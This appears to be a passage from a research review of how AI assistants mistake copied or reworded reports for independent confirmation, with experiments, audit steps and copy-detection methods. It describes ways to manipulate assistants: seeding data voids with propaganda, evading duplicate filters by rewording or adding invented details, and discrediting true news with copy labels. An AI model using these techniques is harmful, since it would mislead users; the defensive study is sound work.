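This is reasonable evidence against a broad effect, but both explanations could be true. Seeding should work best in a data void, so a successful campaign might leave the same pattern. The researchers acknowledge this possibility but consider it unlikely here, because the Pravda sites translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media cover the subject. With only 13 questions, the study can't rule it out.

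### Why the results differ

The results of the altered-page experiment and the propaganda tests seem to conflict because they gave the assistants very different problems. No page on the web contradicts a recommendation for a restaurant that doesn't exist, and it is plausible that there is another good place for tacos. The monastery story competed with news reports of the Russian attack, and NewsGuard had written a fact-check of every story in the NPR test. The rabies hoax had almost no such competition because of how the question was worded.

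A working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, supports this explanation. NPR reports that the paper found AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and others also found that fact-checking articles in a model's training data can greatly improve its answers.

The product and the language also matter. According to NewsGuard, when DeepSeek was asked in Mandarin about the Taiwanese petition, it cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik to support the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited a site from a network of fake news outlets in answer to the same question. ChatGPT had traced the figures to state media, so the existence of bad pages can't fully explain the other assistants' answers.

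Some of the disagreement comes from scoring. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, found that Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer. A refusal doesn't spread the claim, although it leaves the user uninformed. In an earlier NewsGuard audit, summarized in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, refusals fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, while the rate of false claims rose from 18% to 35%. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard's 33% figure for the Pravda network came from obscure questions and included answers that mentioned a claim only to flag it as disinformation.

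### A small audit of one topic

Published averages are therefore a poor guide to a particular product and subject. A reader can get a rough figure in an afternoon:

1. Write ten questions about the topic that need different answers. For bicycle lamps, one might ask about running time, waterproofing and repairs. Rephrasing one question ten times would exaggerate recurrence.
2. Ask each question three times, in a new conversation each time, with web search switched on. Save every answer and note the version of the product. Repetition matters because sources change from run to run. Goyal and colleagues repeated questions to Reddit's own AI search within hours, and only 42% of pairs of runs used exactly the same posts. For questions from smaller communities, the figure was 25%.
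3. List the cited pages, counting each page once per answer. Mark those that users wrote and those that AI appears to have written. A site's own description is better evidence of AI writing than a detector, but few sites disclose it.
4. Calculate the user-written and AI-written shares of all citations. For each page, divide the number of questions for which it turned up at least once by ten. Report answers without citations separately, because their sources are unknown.
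5. Open the pages that recur most and trace their main claims to an origin.
6. Put the same questions to another assistant and compare the pages it cites, not just its conclusions.

Suppose 48 of the 120 citations in the 30 answers about lamps lead to user-written pages, a share of 40%. If one Reddit thread turns up for seven of the ten questions, its recurrence is 0.7. A thread in which a dozen owners separately timed their lamps would be a good reason to trust those answers on running time. If the thread only repeats the rumor about the battery, all the answers that rely on it for that claim count as one report.

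With only ten questions, a difference between 40% and 50% could easily be due to chance. The audit also misses pages that the assistant read but did not cite, and anything it learned in training. The audit works best for finding the one or two pages that deserve a closer look.

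## Testing whether a model mistakes copies for confirmation

An audit can show that seven of ten answers depend on one Reddit thread, but it can't show whether the assistant counts repetitions of that thread as one report or as a dozen. Experiments can, because the researchers write the reports themselves and know which are copies. They keep the claim fixed, change one feature of the reports at a time, and compare how readily the model accepts the claim.

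For the Veldra rumor, the first version of the test prompt might show one owner's post about a lamp that dies after two hours. A second version would show the same post on three websites, and a third would show it in three different wordings. A fourth would add a note that all three posts trace back to one owner. A fifth would show posts from three owners who each timed their own lamp.

The fifth version should clearly make the model more confident. The fourth should leave it exactly as confident as it was with one post, because a repost is not evidence for or against a claim. The second and third versions are harder to score. Identical wording should make the model suspect copying, but three posts in different words could be relays or independent reports.

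Researchers usually invent the people and events in the claims so that the model can't answer from memory. This puts every test in a data void, where repetition should have the most influence.

### The human baseline

Psychologists tested people for this mistake first. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) compared a true consensus, in which several primary sources had independently reached the same conclusion, with a false one that lacked such independent support. In four experiments, participants were equally confident in both. Economists call a similar mistake "correlation neglect". Shao and colleagues list Enke and Zimmermann's *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019) among the human studies that led people to try telling language models to count each source once.

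In another study, *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, 78 American adults judged 60 real-world claims from mock social media posts. Some posts disagreed, some agreed independently, and some agreed because their writers had used the same sources. Almost all participants moved their beliefs toward the consensus. An assistant that counts the same evidence twice is therefore making a common human mistake, and its users may not notice.

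### One report against three reprints

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) ran nearly the whole set of comparisons on four models: Llama 3.2 and phi4, which are small and run on a local computer, and Google's larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model saw 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented news outlets, and had to answer "true" or "false". Without any report, no model accepted more than 1% of the claims.

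| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Ten identical reports, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, with a note that they are reprints of one wire story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
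| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

*Share of the false claims that each model accepted as true.*

Replacing one report with three reprints moved both small models from mostly rejecting the claims to mostly accepting them. Phi4 changed 55 of its 80 answers from false to true and none from true to false. Gemini Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so its acceptance rate had little room to rise. Gemini Pro's rate rose by an amount small enough to be chance.

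The small models also responded to the number of outlets. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims, so repetition alone had no effect on it. phi4 responded to both repetition and the number of outlets. An operator would therefore do better with either model by posting one text under three names than by posting it three times under one name.

Telling the small models that the reports were reprints made no significant difference. With the same note, Gemini Pro's acceptance should have returned to about 64%, the figure for one report, but it fell to zero. Gemini Pro also rejected every true claim about invented people that carried the note. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the story instead of using it to count sources. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise any model's acceptance. Gemini Pro therefore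 followed notes only when they cast doubt on a story, which is useful against rumors but would let someone discredit true news by labeling it a copy.

The researchers also tried a plain table, with no instruction, that listed the same original story as the source of each report. Gemini Pro accepted 1% of the claims, about the same as with the note. Flash's acceptance fell to 49% and Llama's to 42%, so both responded more to the table than to the note. phi4 stayed at 88%. The way an assistant presents a lineage to its model may matter as much as whether it has a lineage to present.

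Gemini Pro accepted all 80 claims when three outlets reported them in different words. This may have been reasonable, since three reporters who had each checked the story would also have used different words. But the result shows that different wording can be enough for an unlabeled rewrite to pass as confirmation. This matters for assistants because they reword nearly everything they relay. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Naphade in which paraphrased repetition could persuade models more than distinct supporting documents did.

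### What a forced answer hides

Offering only "true" and "false" as answers affects these figures. Metales and colleagues repeated part of the test with "unsure" as a third option, which is the sensible answer to one unverified report about a stranger. Gemini Pro called 11% of the claims true after one report and was unsure about the rest. It called 59% true after three identical reports and 100% true after three differently worded ones.

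Identical copies change Gemini Pro's answers a great deal, although the forced answers made the effect look small. The third option also makes its response to the note look better. With the note, it was unsure about every claim, close to its answer for a single report. phi4 called 33% of the claims true after one report and 96% after three copies.

In both versions, the models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the prompt showed which were true. The percentages therefore measure how strongly the reports persuade a model, not how well it detects falsehoods.

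Copies had less influence when the claims contradicted facts the models had already learned. Three identical reports raised phi4's acceptance of these false claims from 7% to 24%, and Gemini Pro's from 6% to 16%. But the models rejected reports of real changes to familiar facts about as often. Prior knowledge makes a model less likely to accept a report that a politician has died, for example, whether the report is true or false.

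Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten identical reports than with three. Length doesn't explain this for phi4, which still accepted 93% of the claims when three copies appeared among seven unrelated reports. The drop may partly reflect a tendency to discount identical text. When the three identical reports carried the names Reuters, AP and BBC News, phi4's acceptance fell from 90% to 55%. Those names should have made the reports more credible, but rival news organizations seldom publish the same sentence independently.

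None of these four models was among the strongest of late 2026, and Gemini Pro ran at its lowest reasoning setting. The result for the two small models still matters to anyone who uses a cheap model to filter or summarize search results. When Metales and colleagues removed detected copies before the models saw them, all four accepted fewer copied lies.

### Repetition against a more credible source

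In the tests so far, all the reports agreed. On the web, an official page may contradict a rumor that many users repeat, and the assistant has to choose between them. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) examines this choice in 13 models with public weights. The researchers gave each model two tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, building or product, such as a date of birth. They then measured how much adding a source's name above each table changed the probability of each answer.

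The models' preferences were sensible at first. Overall they favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The researchers then gave the social media side an advantage in three different ways:

- Two users each had their own table, with identical contents. This shifted the models' preferences by an average of 34 percentage points, and all 13 now favored the users over the government.
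- One user's table appeared twice. The shift was 30 points, and the models again favored the repeated information.
- Two users' names stood above a single table. The shift was only 6 points, and the models kept to the government's version.

The models gave much more weight to a duplicate of one user's table than to a second user's name, even though only the second user could be another source. The repeated text influenced them, and the number of sources had little effect. Quoting a rumor in every reply to a forum thread could therefore make a model give it more weight, even if all the quotations are clearly attributed to the same person.

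This differs from Llama's behavior in the experiment with news outlets, where repetition under one name had no effect. Llama had to accept or reject a single claim, while the other models had to choose between two. Repetition can have a small effect that decides a choice between equally plausible answers but isn't enough to make a model accept a claim outright.

An instruction to assess the credibility of the sources and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases didn't restore the original preferences. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition on choices between government and social media sources from 33.2 points to 7.2.

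The training also made the model respond more similarly whether two users had separate tables or shared one. That is right if the second user copied the first, but wrong if both observed the fact themselves. The experiment had no condition in which the second source had clearly gathered its own information, so it can't show whether the trained model still gives real confirmation enough weight.

### Recognizing a copy without discounting it

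A model might double count because it fails to detect that two reports share an origin, or because it detects this and still gives both full weight. Krishna and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations using medical research, where one clinical trial often leads to several publications. These may report different details, but they describe the same patients, so they are evidence from only one trial.

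In one case, the claim was that the drug erenumab reduces migraines. In the recognition task, the model saw the main report of a trial called STRIVE, then a later analysis of STRIVE and a report of a separate trial, ARISE. It had to pick which of the two was independent of the first report. In the aggregation task, which took place in a separate conversation, it saw the main STRIVE report and one further publication. It had to judge the evidence as a whole, including whether the new publication independently corroborated the claim.

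GPT-5.5 picked the independent trial in all 10 recognition runs for each of three medical claims. But in all 15 runs of the aggregation task, it called the second publication from the same trial independent corroboration, even though both publications covered the same patients. It did not make this mistake with exact copies. In 45 control runs, where the researchers added an exact repeat or nothing, it always reported a duplicate or no change.

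The 15 runs cover only three cases, each repeated five times, so their consistency shows that the behavior is stable but not that it is common. The two tasks also differ in difficulty. A question about which of two publications is independent indicates what to check, while the other task requires the model to compare the trials without being prompted to. GPT-5.5 may therefore have failed to check the lineage, rather than checking it and ignoring the result.

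A follow-up on one of the three claims supports that reading. When the researchers told GPT-5.5 that the publications came from the same trial, or gave it a general rule about dependent studies, it stopped calling the second one independent. Its original mistake was probably that it hadn't checked whether the publications were related. Qwen3-4B, a small model, still called the second publication independent in every run, so it failed to use the information even when it had it.

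Kawada and Kellis found a more extreme form of the second problem. They gave models proposed answers to logic puzzles and tested separately whether a model could tell that an answer was wrong and whether it would use that answer. Models used 93% to 100% of the answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. One model rejected every invalid answer and still used them all. The study tested wrong answers rather than copied reports, but a model that behaved the same way with reports could recognize a relay and still count it as confirmation.

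The researchers also looked inside some of the models. In Llama, they could detect a signal for whether the proposed answer was valid, but changing that signal barely affected the final answer, whereas in Gemma it did affect the answer. When they altered an answer by intervening inside a model, the model's stated verdict could change afterward to match. An assistant's claim that it treated five posts as one source is therefore weak evidence that it did.

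### Discounting without recognizing a copy

The reverse also happens. A model may give a second report less weight than the first for reasons unrelated to its origin. Kawada and Kellis describe how a message changes a model's opinion with a formula that, in simplified form, is:

new log-odds = w × old log-odds + pull of the message

A perfect Bayesian reasoner has a w of 1 because it keeps the full weight of its earlier evidence when new evidence arrives. On arithmetic problems, the nine models tested had w values between 0.20 and 0.65, so each new message partly displaced the model's prior.

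Suppose w is 0.5, the model starts at even odds, and the same formula applies each time a message arrives. The first message has its full pull. When an identical second message arrives, the first one's contribution halves, so the total is 1.5 times the pull of one message rather than 2 times. The total rises to 1.75 after a third copy and never reaches 2, however many follow. Kawada and Kellis did find that messages in sequence had less effect together than the sum of their separate effects.

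This limit resembles Clemen and Winkler's limit for dependent sources, but its formula has no term for lineage, so the model would discount five separately timed lamps just as much as five reposts. A test that includes only copies could therefore make such a model seem to recognize them when it doesn't. A good test also has to include independent reports and check that they still raise the model's confidence.

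### How models respond when the lineage is explicit

For *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which observers recorded something, such as where an object was, and messengers passed the records on. They told the model in the prompt which record each message came from and asked it to choose between two conflicting versions of the facts.

The researchers changed the messages one step at a time. They first repeated one message, then had a second messenger deliver the same record, and finally gave the second messenger a separate record. Only the last step adds evidence, so the first two numbers in each row of the table should be close to zero.

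| Model | Same message repeated | Second messenger, same record | Second messenger, separate record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −7.0 | 8.3 | 20.0 |

*Change in the models' choices at each step, in percentage points. A minus sign marks a shift in the opposite direction.*

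GPT-5.4 came closest to the right pattern. For Claude Opus 4.7, the first two steps together moved choices by 27 points, as much as the separate record did afterward, so the model gave a relayed copy about half the effect of a second independent report. Repeating a message moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 23 points in the other direction, as if the repetition counted against the claim. An assistant with this error would doubt a true report because many people had shared it.

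A newer version isn't always better at this. Qwen3.8-27B responded to a separate record only about a third as much as the earlier Qwen3.5-27B did. The result also depends on what else the model has to weigh. In another part of the experiment, where the sources' past accuracy also varied, making the records separate changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points. It almost always sided with the source that had been more accurate, so other factors could have little effect.

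The gap between recognizing the more reliable source and using that knowledge was clearest when the sources differed in past accuracy. One source had been right in seven of eight earlier reports and the other in four of eight. Qwen3.8-27B identified the better source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the two histories did not change any of its choices. GPT-6 Sol identified the better source every time, and swapping the histories completely reversed its choices. The two models would have scored almost the same on a test that only covered identifying the better source.

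GPT-5.4 did well on the fictional scenarios and GPT-5.5 failed on the medical publications, most likely because only the scenarios stated which record each messenger had. The tests show that strong models can use a lineage, but only the medical test required the model to work one out, by inferring from titles, identifiers and passages that two publications came from the same trial. The second publication also contained new details, which made it look less like a relay.

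### Whether instructions help

Zhang, Jiang and Lu also tested whether they could get three Qwen models to use what they recognized. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the question, without adding new ones, raised the effect of exchanging the sources' histories from 1 to 26 points. Giving the model an organized list of those facts together with a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64 points. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, still ignored the histories, but the rule raised the effect of separate records from 36 to 58 points.

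In the medical tests, telling the models to group publications by trial also had mixed results. For two further claims, the instruction reduced GPT-5.5's mistakes from four in five runs to none, and GPT-5.5 still counted the independent trial. Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B made the mistake in every run, with or without the instruction. Krishna and colleagues had to discard many of the smaller models' answers for not following the required format, so comparisons between those models are less certain.

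Instructions can also weaken evidence that deserves its full weight. In *Copies or Sources?* (2026), Gao and colleagues compared models' answers with the exact result of Bayes' rule for sensors that err independently. According to Shao and colleagues, statements about sources could reduce the influence of distinct documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds. This small loss would lower a model's answer from 80% to 78% or 79%. Shao and colleagues add that results in this and similar tests depend on the model and the setting. In their own experiment, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol almost exactly followed an instruction to count each source once, even where it was the wrong rule.

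### What a supplied lineage leaves unknown about live search

In most of these tests, the researchers stated in the prompt where the sources got their information, using a note, a table or a trial's name. The posts about the Veldra 3 don't include this, so an assistant would first have to discover that the Reddit user had read the forum. Otherwise it would still double count, even if it used stated origins perfectly. ChatGPT did trace the Taiwanese petition figures to state media, but one success doesn't show how often assistants manage this.

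The differently worded news reports are the closest to live search, because the model received no information about which reports were based on others. But for the same reason, nobody can say what the right answer was. A test of live search needs reports whose origins the researchers know and the model could discover, for example through a link, a date or an odd detail that two pages share.

Unlike the test prompts, real pages have dates, usernames and comments that might expose a copy, but they are also long, and the relevant sentence may be a small part of the text. The search system may already have removed identical pages, which would make a model's mistakes with exact copies matter less than its mistakes with rewrites. An assistant can also look for more evidence before answering, while the models in these tests had to judge what they were given.

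Researchers could test this without publishing anything false. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov intercepted research agents' searches to alter one page. The same method could return five pages about an invented lamp, with the same number of sites and similar wording in every run. In half of the runs, each page would come from an owner who had timed their own lamp. In the other half, four of the pages would repeat the fifth, with links or other clues that an agent could follow. If the agent were equally confident in both halves, it would be counting pages rather than independent timings. A log of the pages it opened would show whether it had missed the clues or found and ignored them.

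## Detecting that reports share an origin

Assistants often cite several pages that got a claim from the same place. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, all of which had passed an automatic check for correctness. In 85 answers (33.2%), the main claim had several citations, but these did not go back to two separate origins. Counting the cited websites would not have revealed this, because nearly every answer cites more than one. The figure comes from a single, mainly Chinese-language service and may differ elsewhere.

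In most of the experiments in the previous section, the models were told which reports were copies. Without that information, software can look for signs of copying in links and credits, near-identical text, shared unusual details, shared errors, and timing. Links are the easiest of these to interpret, and timing is the hardest.

### Links and credits

Some copies can be recognized by a link, a repost label or a news agency's name at the top. Twitter, now X, also records who follows and reposts whom, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) describes algorithms that use these records to estimate which users depend on each other.

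But credits are easy to lose. Metales and colleagues also collected 167 pairs of differently worded news articles that seemed to cover the same event. Only 9 pairs (5%) carried the same agency or press-release credit. When the researchers read 40 of the pairs, they found that 7 (18%) shared a source, such as an interview that both articles retold. A missing credit is therefore poor evidence of independence. Few texts have a stored record of their lineage, which would make the other methods largely unnecessary.

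### Near-identical text

The usual way to find copies without credits is to break each text into overlapping sequences of words, called shingles, and compare the two sets. In the Veldra story, the assistant's answer on day 5 was "According to users, Veldra switched to a cheaper battery in the spring." The forum post on day 6 was "Confirmed: Veldra switched to a cheaper battery in the spring." Ignoring capitals and punctuation, the answer has ten three-word shingles, from "according to users" to "in the spring". The post has eight, and seven of them also occur in the answer. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of different shingles in both texts together:

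Jaccard similarity = 7 / (10 + 8 − 7) = 7/11 ≈ 0.64

Identical sets score 1, and sets with nothing in common score 0. The answer on day 12, "Multiple sources confirm that Veldra moved to a cheaper battery," shares only "to a cheaper" and "a cheaper battery" with the first answer, so it scores 2/16, or about 0.13. With a cutoff of 0.6, the method would detect that the forum post came from the assistant, the step that closed the loop, but would miss the connection between the two answers.

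Comparing every pair of texts takes too long in a large collection, since 200,000 articles form about 20 billion pairs. A method called MinHash speeds up the comparison. A hash function gives every shingle an effectively random number that is always the same for that shingle, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each text. In the example, the smallest number among all 11 shingles is equally likely to belong to any of them. The two texts have the same minimum only if it belongs to one of the seven shingles they share, so the chance of a match is 7/11, which is the Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with many hash functions and counts the matches to estimate the similarity. With 64 functions, the estimate is typically off by about six percentage points. According to *Syntactic Clustering of the Web*, a few hundred bytes per page are enough for such comparisons. The program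 then groups texts that have part of their lists of minimums in common and compares only texts in the same group.

Metales and colleagues ran MinHash on 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 news outlets published between 2017 and 2019, using five-word shingles from the first 2,000 characters of each. With a cutoff of 0.6, the program linked 37,705 articles (18.9%) to a near-copy in another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many copies.

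The researchers then classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs, both outlets had printed the same agency story. Another 40 pairs came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other licensed material such as columns, 8 came from press releases, and one was an aggregator's republication. An assistant may recognize an agency story from its credit but not know that one company owns three newspapers with different names. An AI system drafted the classifications. In a blind check of 100 pairs, two of the researchers agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was truly dependent.

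The other 27 pairs were mistakes, all involving boilerplate such as login pages, paywall notices and report templates. Deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles removed 24 of the mistakes, but also 7 of the 123 real links. *Epstein Files Engine* (2026) describes a newspaper's tool that makes the same distinction when finding duplicates among about 2.7 million pages of released documents. The guidelines treat two records on the same form as distinct, and likewise unrelated documents with the same footer, but they treat two copies of a page with different redactions as near-duplicates. A check of 400 pairs suggested that about 1.4% of the pairs the tool treated as distinct were duplicates.

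Shingles can usually link a lightly edited copy to its source, but not a rewritten one. Metales and colleagues took 200 articles and removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text, much as newspapers trim agency stories. The program still linked 92% of them to their originals. The researchers then asked phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to rewrite the same articles as another newspaper would, keeping every name and number. The program linked none of the 600 rewrites. In the Veldra story, the program would find the copy on day 6 only because a person had pasted in the assistant's words.

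### Checking whether a later report adds anything

A rewrite usually keeps the original's names and numbers, while a reporter who investigates separately tends to find another witness or another figure. Metales and colleagues therefore built a test of how much of a later report is new. Their program lists the people, places, organizations, dates and amounts in both reports, along with any quotations, and calculates:

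novelty = items that appear only in the later report / all items in the later report

If a later article has ten such items and eight of them were already in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. The program treats anything below 0.4 as a copy.

| Later report | Share treated as copies |
|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 91% |
| Rewrite by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% |
| Rewrite by Llama 3.2 | 81% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 74% |
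| News article from the same source as the earlier one | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 1% |

The test separates machine rewrites from independent reports very well. A randomly chosen rewrite had lower novelty than a randomly chosen independent report 98% to 99% of the time. But the test identified only 11 of 63 articles that outlets had written from a shared source without using a machine. Journalists who rework an agency story usually add names and figures of their own, so the test classifies their articles as independent.

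Some of those additions may be real reporting, so dismissing the whole article as a copy would also be wrong. The test measures the novelty of a whole article, but an article can add a new quotation from the mayor and still take its account of the accident entirely from the agency. The test also leaves out what a report says about the names in it. If one article says that the minister confirmed a plan and another says that the minister denied it, both contain the same items, so the denial looks like a copy.

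Shingles were better at finding the articles that journalists had reworked, because some of those articles kept long passages of the original, so the two methods are worth using together. Newer techniques that compare the meaning of texts were of limited help. They gave independent reports of an event similarity scores nearly as high as those of the rewrites, since accurate reports of the same event should have similar meanings.

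For the rewrites with invented details, the researchers prompted phi4 to add three or four plausible names, numbers, places or quotations, so that the result would read like independent reporting. The test cannot show whether a new witness exists. A detail that a model makes up by accident will have the same effect.

*Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) calls it a false split when software counts one origin as two, and a false merge when it counts two origins as one. Raising the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.5 would have reduced false splits, catching 95% of phi4's plain rewrites and 86% of those with invented details. It would also have merged 5 of the 100 independent reports with the earlier article instead of 1.

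False merges would be much more common in a forum thread, because posts are short. If a second cyclist writes "My Veldra 3 also dies after two hours," the post has zero novelty because it contains no name or number that was not in the first one, even though the cyclist timed a different lamp. Comparing shingles can also cause a false merge, because there are few ways to say that a lamp died after two hours. The words "my" and "also" are better evidence of a separate observation than any similarity score, although someone who is lying can use them too.

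A model's writing style is not much help either. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified which model had written a passage about financial risk with 98.7% accuracy. This fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and 29.0% after a change of style, although it was still easy to tell that a machine had written the text. Even identifying the model would not reveal where it got a claim, because the same assistant can relay independent observations and different assistants can repeat a single guess.

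Zhao and colleagues trained two small models to read the cited pages and judge how many separate origins they had. On a test set, the models scored 0.89 and 0.90 out of 1 for their judgments of independence. This is promising because a model can use several kinds of clue at once. But ordinary web pages may well be harder, because the researchers created many of the test cases by adding documents to real search results, and human experts discarded cases where they disagreed with the official verdict.

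### What removing the copies did

Metales and colleagues also tested whether detection protects a model that reads the news. They simulated a stream of reports and had one language model, the judge, decide which claims another model should learn. The judge saw either every report of a claim or only the earliest report from each group of articles that the software had linked as copies.

In the first version, a lie appeared once and then in ten verbatim copies, and the simulation set the shingle method's detection rate for copies at 92%. Filtering to one report per chain lowered the share of lies that the judges accepted by 24 percentage points for phi4, 22 for Llama 3.2, 16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash improved least because it already accepted most claims after one report. The share of true claims accepted fell by 0.5 to 4.2 points. When the copies were reworded,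 the filter made no difference.

The researchers then inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran both the shingle method and the novelty test on them.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lies in reprinted articles | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Lies in AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Lies in AI rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
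| Lies from two coordinated outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True claims | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

*Share of claims that each judge accepted.*

The first row makes the filter look better than it is, because the researchers had found those reprinted articles with the shingle method. The results for rewrites don't have this problem and are the most encouraging in the study. However, the judges read only the inserted sentence and the outlet's name, and all the lies appeared in the same 20 sets of rewrites.

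The filter that protected Llama 3.2 from repeated false claims also lowered its acceptance of true claims by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept both. Keeping only one report per chain also discards any information the others added. Shao and colleagues calculated this loss for reports that are not exact copies.

A program that detects most copies of a report can still fail when there are many copies. If it finds each copy 92% of the time, it will miss at least one of ten with a probability of 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. The missed copy then looks like a second source. In the first simulation, a rule that accepted any claim with two apparent origins let in 57% of the copied lies for this reason, so whoever spreads a lie gains by sending more copies.

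That calculation assumes that the misses are unrelated. When Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, the novelty test missed copies in only 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected if misses were unrelated. The test caught every version of most articles, but some articles seem hard to match however a model rewrites them.

### Shared errors

Shared mistakes can reveal copying even where there is no prose to compare, as in a table of dates. A watch has one correct release year but many possible wrong ones, so two websites that give the same wrong year probably have a common source, whereas two that give the right year may each have looked it up. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used this idea in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009) to derive a formula for the probability that one source copied from another.

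By default, they assume that a source working independently is wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its entries from the other source. The probability that two independent sources give the same wrong answer is then 0.2² / 100, or 0.0004. If one copies from the other, the probability is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0004, or about 0.16, which is 400 times as high. The probability of a shared correct answer rises much less, from 0.64 without copying to 0.768 with it, a ratio of 1.2. Disagreement is one-fifth as likely with copying as without it. These ratios work like the likelihood ratios for the lamp reports, but here the claim being tested is that one source copied from the other.

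Suppose two websites list the release years of ten watches, and before comparing the lists we put the probability of copying at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The lists agree on eight years and disagree on two.

| What the sites share | Odds of copying | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Eight correct years | 1/4 × 1.2⁸ / 5² ≈ 0.04 | 4% |
| Seven correct years and one wrong one | 1/4 × 1.2⁷ × 400 / 5² ≈ 14.3 | 93% |

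If both sites date the Casio F-91W to 1991, that single error raises the probability from 4% to 93%. The result depends heavily on how many wrong answers are plausible. People who get a release year wrong are usually off by a year or two, so ten wrong answers may be a more realistic assumption than 100. That would lower the probability to 59%, which is enough to justify investigating but not to conclude that anyone copied.

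The formula requires knowing which answers are wrong, but finding that out is often the purpose of comparing the sources. Dong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating which answers are right and estimating which sources copied. In their example, five sources list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sources have copied most of their entries from a third. A majority vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The program first flags every pair that agrees often, and it gives even the two sources not involved in the copying an 87% probability of copying. It then gives the suspected copies less weight and votes again. By the new results, the uninvolved pair shared only correct answers, so their probability falls to 18%. The copiers share errors, so they remain flagged. The vote now gets four employers right, and an extended version that also estimates each source's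 accuracy gets all five.

The researchers tried this on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookstores. For 100 of the books, they checked the results against the author names on the covers. A majority vote was right for 71 books, and accounting for copying raised this to 83. The full method, which also considered the bookstores' accuracy and similar spellings, was right for 89. Bookstores that others often copied were not especially reliable, and a vote among ten of them was right only 58% of the time.

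Later work kept the principle but found limits. *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives an example in which two sources share four correct values, each of which adds almost nothing to the evidence for copying. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* notes that the method fails when sources copy from a good source, because there are few errors to share. The harm is limited because the copied information is mostly right, but one good source still looks like several. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) found that the program could process equally suspicious sources in a different order from one run to the next, so getting consistent results required a fixed order.

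Deciding who copied from whom requires further evidence. If a website is much less accurate on the entries it shares with another site than on its other entries, it probably copied the shared ones from that site. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009) recommends this comparison for finding sites that copy only part of their information. In a closed loop, a forum and an assistant copy from each other, which the standard model assumes never happens. However, violating this assumption barely affected the results in a simulation by Dong and colleagues.

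The method is harder to apply to assistants' answers. Under the formula, an error that two language models share would be strong evidence of copying, but Kim and colleagues found that models often share errors anyway. Dong and colleagues proposed giving less weight to common errors, but this requires knowing which errors are common. The formula may be unusable for a single rumor on a forum, because the people who post about the Veldra 3 have not all answered the same ten questions.

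### Timing

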